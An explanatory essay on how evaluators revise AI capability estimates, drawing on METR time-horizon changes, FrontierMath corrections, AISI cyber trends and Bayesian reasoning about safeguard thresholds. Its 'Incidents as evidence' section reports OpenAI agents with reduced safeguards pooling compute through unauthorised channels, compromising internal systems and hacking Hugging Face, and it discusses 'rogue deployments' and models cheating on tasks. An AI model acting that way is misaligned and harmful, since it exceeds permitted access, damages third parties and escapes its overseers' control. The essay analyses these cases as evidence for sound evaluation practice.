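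Changing a test can change the estimates for models that have stayed the same. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR expanded its task suite in January from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. It also moved to different testing software. The estimates for existing models changed considerably.

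| Model | Horizon on the old suite | Horizon on the new suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times GPT-4's on the old suite and 59 times on the new one. Comparing GPT-4's old figure with GPT-5's new one would give a ratio of 25, which matches neither suite. Because the older models' estimates fell and the newer ones' rose, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty, so the new suite measures a slightly different quantity.

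To find out how much of the change came from the software, METR ran five models on the old tasks under both systems. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes under one and 270 under the other, a small difference compared with the uncertainty. Testing the same models both ways is good practice when an evaluator changes a test, because it shows how to convert old results. The new suite also gave more precise estimates for strong models. The top of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

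### When the test was wrong

In March 2026, METR found a mistake in its own calculation. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that its curve-fitting program used regularization, a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. The strongest models still succeed on most of the tasks, so a curve that falls too slowly reaches 50% at too long a task length and overstates their horizons. Removing the penalty's effect lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

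A correction like this should replace the old evidence. Suppose an evaluator put the odds that a capability was present at 1 to 4, and a test result with a likelihood ratio of 4 raised them to even. The evaluator then learns that the correct ratio was 2. Dividing the odds by 4 and multiplying by 2 gives 1 to 2, or 33%. Treating the corrected result as new evidence would give 2 to 1, or 67%, raising the estimate when it should fall.

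METR's remaining uncertainty was larger than the mistake. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to a little over seven, though Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on those tasks. Errors in the estimated task lengths might account for another 25–40% of the same model's horizon, but METR considers that figure very uncertain. Most of these adjustments point downwards, so the published number is probably somewhat high, even after the correction. Subtracting every adjustment would overcorrect, since several address the same problem of too few long tasks.

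The questions can also contain errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. In *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI announced on 11 May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. A month later, after human review, it released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones.

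Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's announcements, reports that the correction raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. This makes sense, since a wrong answer key affects all the models. A developer who had used the old scores to compare two models would therefore have had little to revise. But if every error had caused the right answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model could have scored only 58% on the old version, so a developer who had decided to act at a score of 60% might have been waiting for an impossible result.

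Nobody knew the true scores during the month between the warning and the correction. The sensible response in such a period is to widen the range around the old score, mostly upwards, and rely more on other evidence. Leaving the estimate unchanged until the correction would have meant relying on a score that Epoch had already said was unreliable.

### A revised trend in cyber capability

Trends need revising too, and forecasts are very sensitive to them. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* publicised that figure. By February 2026, AISI had internally revised its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, but it didn't publish this until May. A forecast made in April using the public figure would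 therefore have relied on a rate AISI had already replaced.

In AISI's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about 4.9 doublings, which would take 39 months if the time horizon doubled about every 8 months, or 23 months if it doubled about every 4.7. But about eight months after Sonnet 4.5's release, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to estimate the horizon precisely, but the result is hard to reconcile with either rate. GPT-5.5 also did much better than both trends had predicted.

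AISI had checked whether its 4.7-month estimate depended on any one model. With any single model left out, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The past data were therefore fairly consistent, but this check couldn't test whether progress would continue in the same way, so a forecaster should use a wider range than the one from refitting old data.

Similar results from other groups provide some support for a fast trend. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the company Lyptus Research estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The three groups' estimates are not independent, because Lyptus used METR's method and all three groups measure difficulty by how long tasks take people. If human time is a poor guide to how hard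 tasks are for models, all three could be wrong in the same way.

AISI did not revise its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months again. It said it was unclear whether the two new models were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. A planner can allow for both. Horizons will grow by a factor of 2.4 in the next six months if the old trend resumes after the jump, or by a factor of four if the doubling time is now three months. AISI will probably need longer tasks to tell which is happening, because models already complete nearly all of its current ones. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, and without that limit success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

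### Incidents as evidence

Sometimes the better measurement comes from an accident, such as the breach of Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal cyber evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the breach mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release. Many copies of the model, running with reduced safeguards, pooled their work and computing power through unauthorised channels and also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also concludes that OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face lasting several days.

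The breach showed that many agents working together, with reduced safeguards and a lot of computing power, could break into some real systems without a person directing them to. Agents without that ability would almost never do this by luck, so the likelihood ratio is very large. But it didn't show what one agent could have done alone, how a released model with its usual safeguards would behave, or how many other companies were equally vulnerable.

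The Hugging Face break-in also showed how little evaluators may learn from a record of failures. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the break-in. Someone who knew only the earlier results on those tasks would have had no reason to expect agents working on them to carry out such an attack.

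Some evaluators already had reason to expect something similar. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had concluded earlier in the year that AI companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It based this assessment on benchmarks, open-ended challenges and information about how companies used their agents. A reader convinced by the assessment would have had less to revise in July than one who had dismissed it. However, the breach didn't fully test METR's claim, because OpenAI had started these evaluations itself, though it hadn't permitted what the agents did.

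A lack of incidents is much weaker evidence. Suppose a capable model has a 10% chance each month of causing an incident, and every incident becomes public. A month without one multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 0.9, and a year without one multiplies them by about 0.28. If the company would notice and disclose only half of the incidents, a year without a public one multiplies the odds by 0.54. Companies do miss warning signs. One team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise how significant this was.

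### Whether estimates should fall as easily as they rise

A cautious developer might adopt a ratchet, a rule that lets an estimate of a dangerous capability rise but never fall. One reason is that developers benefit from lower estimates, and it is easy to get a low score by using a poor prompt or too few attempts. Another is that once a particular model has verifiably broken into a hardened network without cheating, later failures can't show that it was unable to.

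But most estimates come from proxies, and if proxy results can raise an estimate but never lower it, the estimate will tend to overstate the danger. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being capable, a capable model would pass a test 60% of the time, and an incapable one would pass by luck 5% of the time. A pass raises the probability to 57%, and a failure lowers it to 4.5%. Since a pass happens 10.5% of the time, the average estimate after the test is still 10%, as it should be. If the evaluator ignores failures, the average rises to 15%. An incapable model that took enough such tests would probably pass one by luck, and the estimate could never come back down.

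Accepting only upward revisions can even make progress look slower. If METR had done this with its new suite, GPT-5's time horizon would have risen to 214 minutes while GPT-4's stayed at 8.5 minutes, a 25-fold difference. METR revised both and found a 59-fold difference. A forecaster who accepted only the upward revisions would therefore have expected dangerous capabilities to arrive later than one who accepted both.

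A better approach is to let evidence move the estimate in both directions but be cautious about removing safeguards. For instance, a developer could add safeguards when the estimated probability rises above 2% and remove them only when it falls below 1%. The gap between the thresholds avoids repeatedly removing and restoring safeguards as the estimate fluctuates, and leaves a margin for the developer's own bias.

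The developer can limit that bias further by deciding in advance what would lower its estimate. Suppose it had promised to lower the estimate if a randomised trial ruled out a fivefold increase in novices' success. Hong and colleagues' results would have met that condition, because the top of their interval was 2.62, but they wouldn't have ruled out a doubling. With the same estimated effect, ruling out a doubling would take at least three times as many participants, or about 480. A developer that chose between these conditions after seeing the results could pick whichever one let it remove the safeguards.

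The trial shows how researchers can change a rule without undermining it. Hong and colleagues registered their plan before participants began, and registered the statistical analysis separately before they learned which participants had used AI. They later cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original target because the materials they had supplied made that target unrealistic. They disclosed this change and made it before they could know which group it would help.

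Rules for lowering an estimate should also cover changes to the test. A rule based on a fixed time horizon or FrontierMath score would have become stricter or looser in 2026 without any change in the models. The developer could promise to recalculate both the threshold and the score whenever the test changes. Some evidence will still fall outside the rules, so the developer also needs a way to make exceptions, preferably with an outside evaluator's agreement. Raising an estimate shouldn't require the same procedure, since the developer may need to act on the day of an incident.

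### Records that outsiders can check

Outsiders can judge a revision only if they can see the earlier estimate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes a dated list of changes, among them the correction of 3 March and the May notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR has also published its analysis code and data from both the old and the new suite. Gus Hamilton used METR's data to try a different type of curve. METR later included that curve in its own comparison, and it predicted results about as well as the original. Epoch likewise keeps the first version of FrontierMath available beside the corrected one.

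These records are especially useful when an estimate changes more than once. METR has put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289, 320 and 293 minutes at different times. Without the list of changes, a reader might think the model had improved and then got worse.

For a dangerous capability, a useful entry would give the exact model version, the test version, the tools and computing budget, the old and new estimates with their ranges, and the reason for the change. It would also state whether the safeguards changed as a result. The measurement date should appear beside the publication date, because they can be months apart, as with AISI's 4.7-month estimate. Missing entries also need an explanation. METR warns that it doesn't measure every notable model, so a model's absence from its list isn't evidence that the model is weak.

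Some results about biological weapons or cyberattacks are too dangerous to publish in full. A developer could still publish the date, direction and reason for each revision, and give an outside evaluator the numbers to check.
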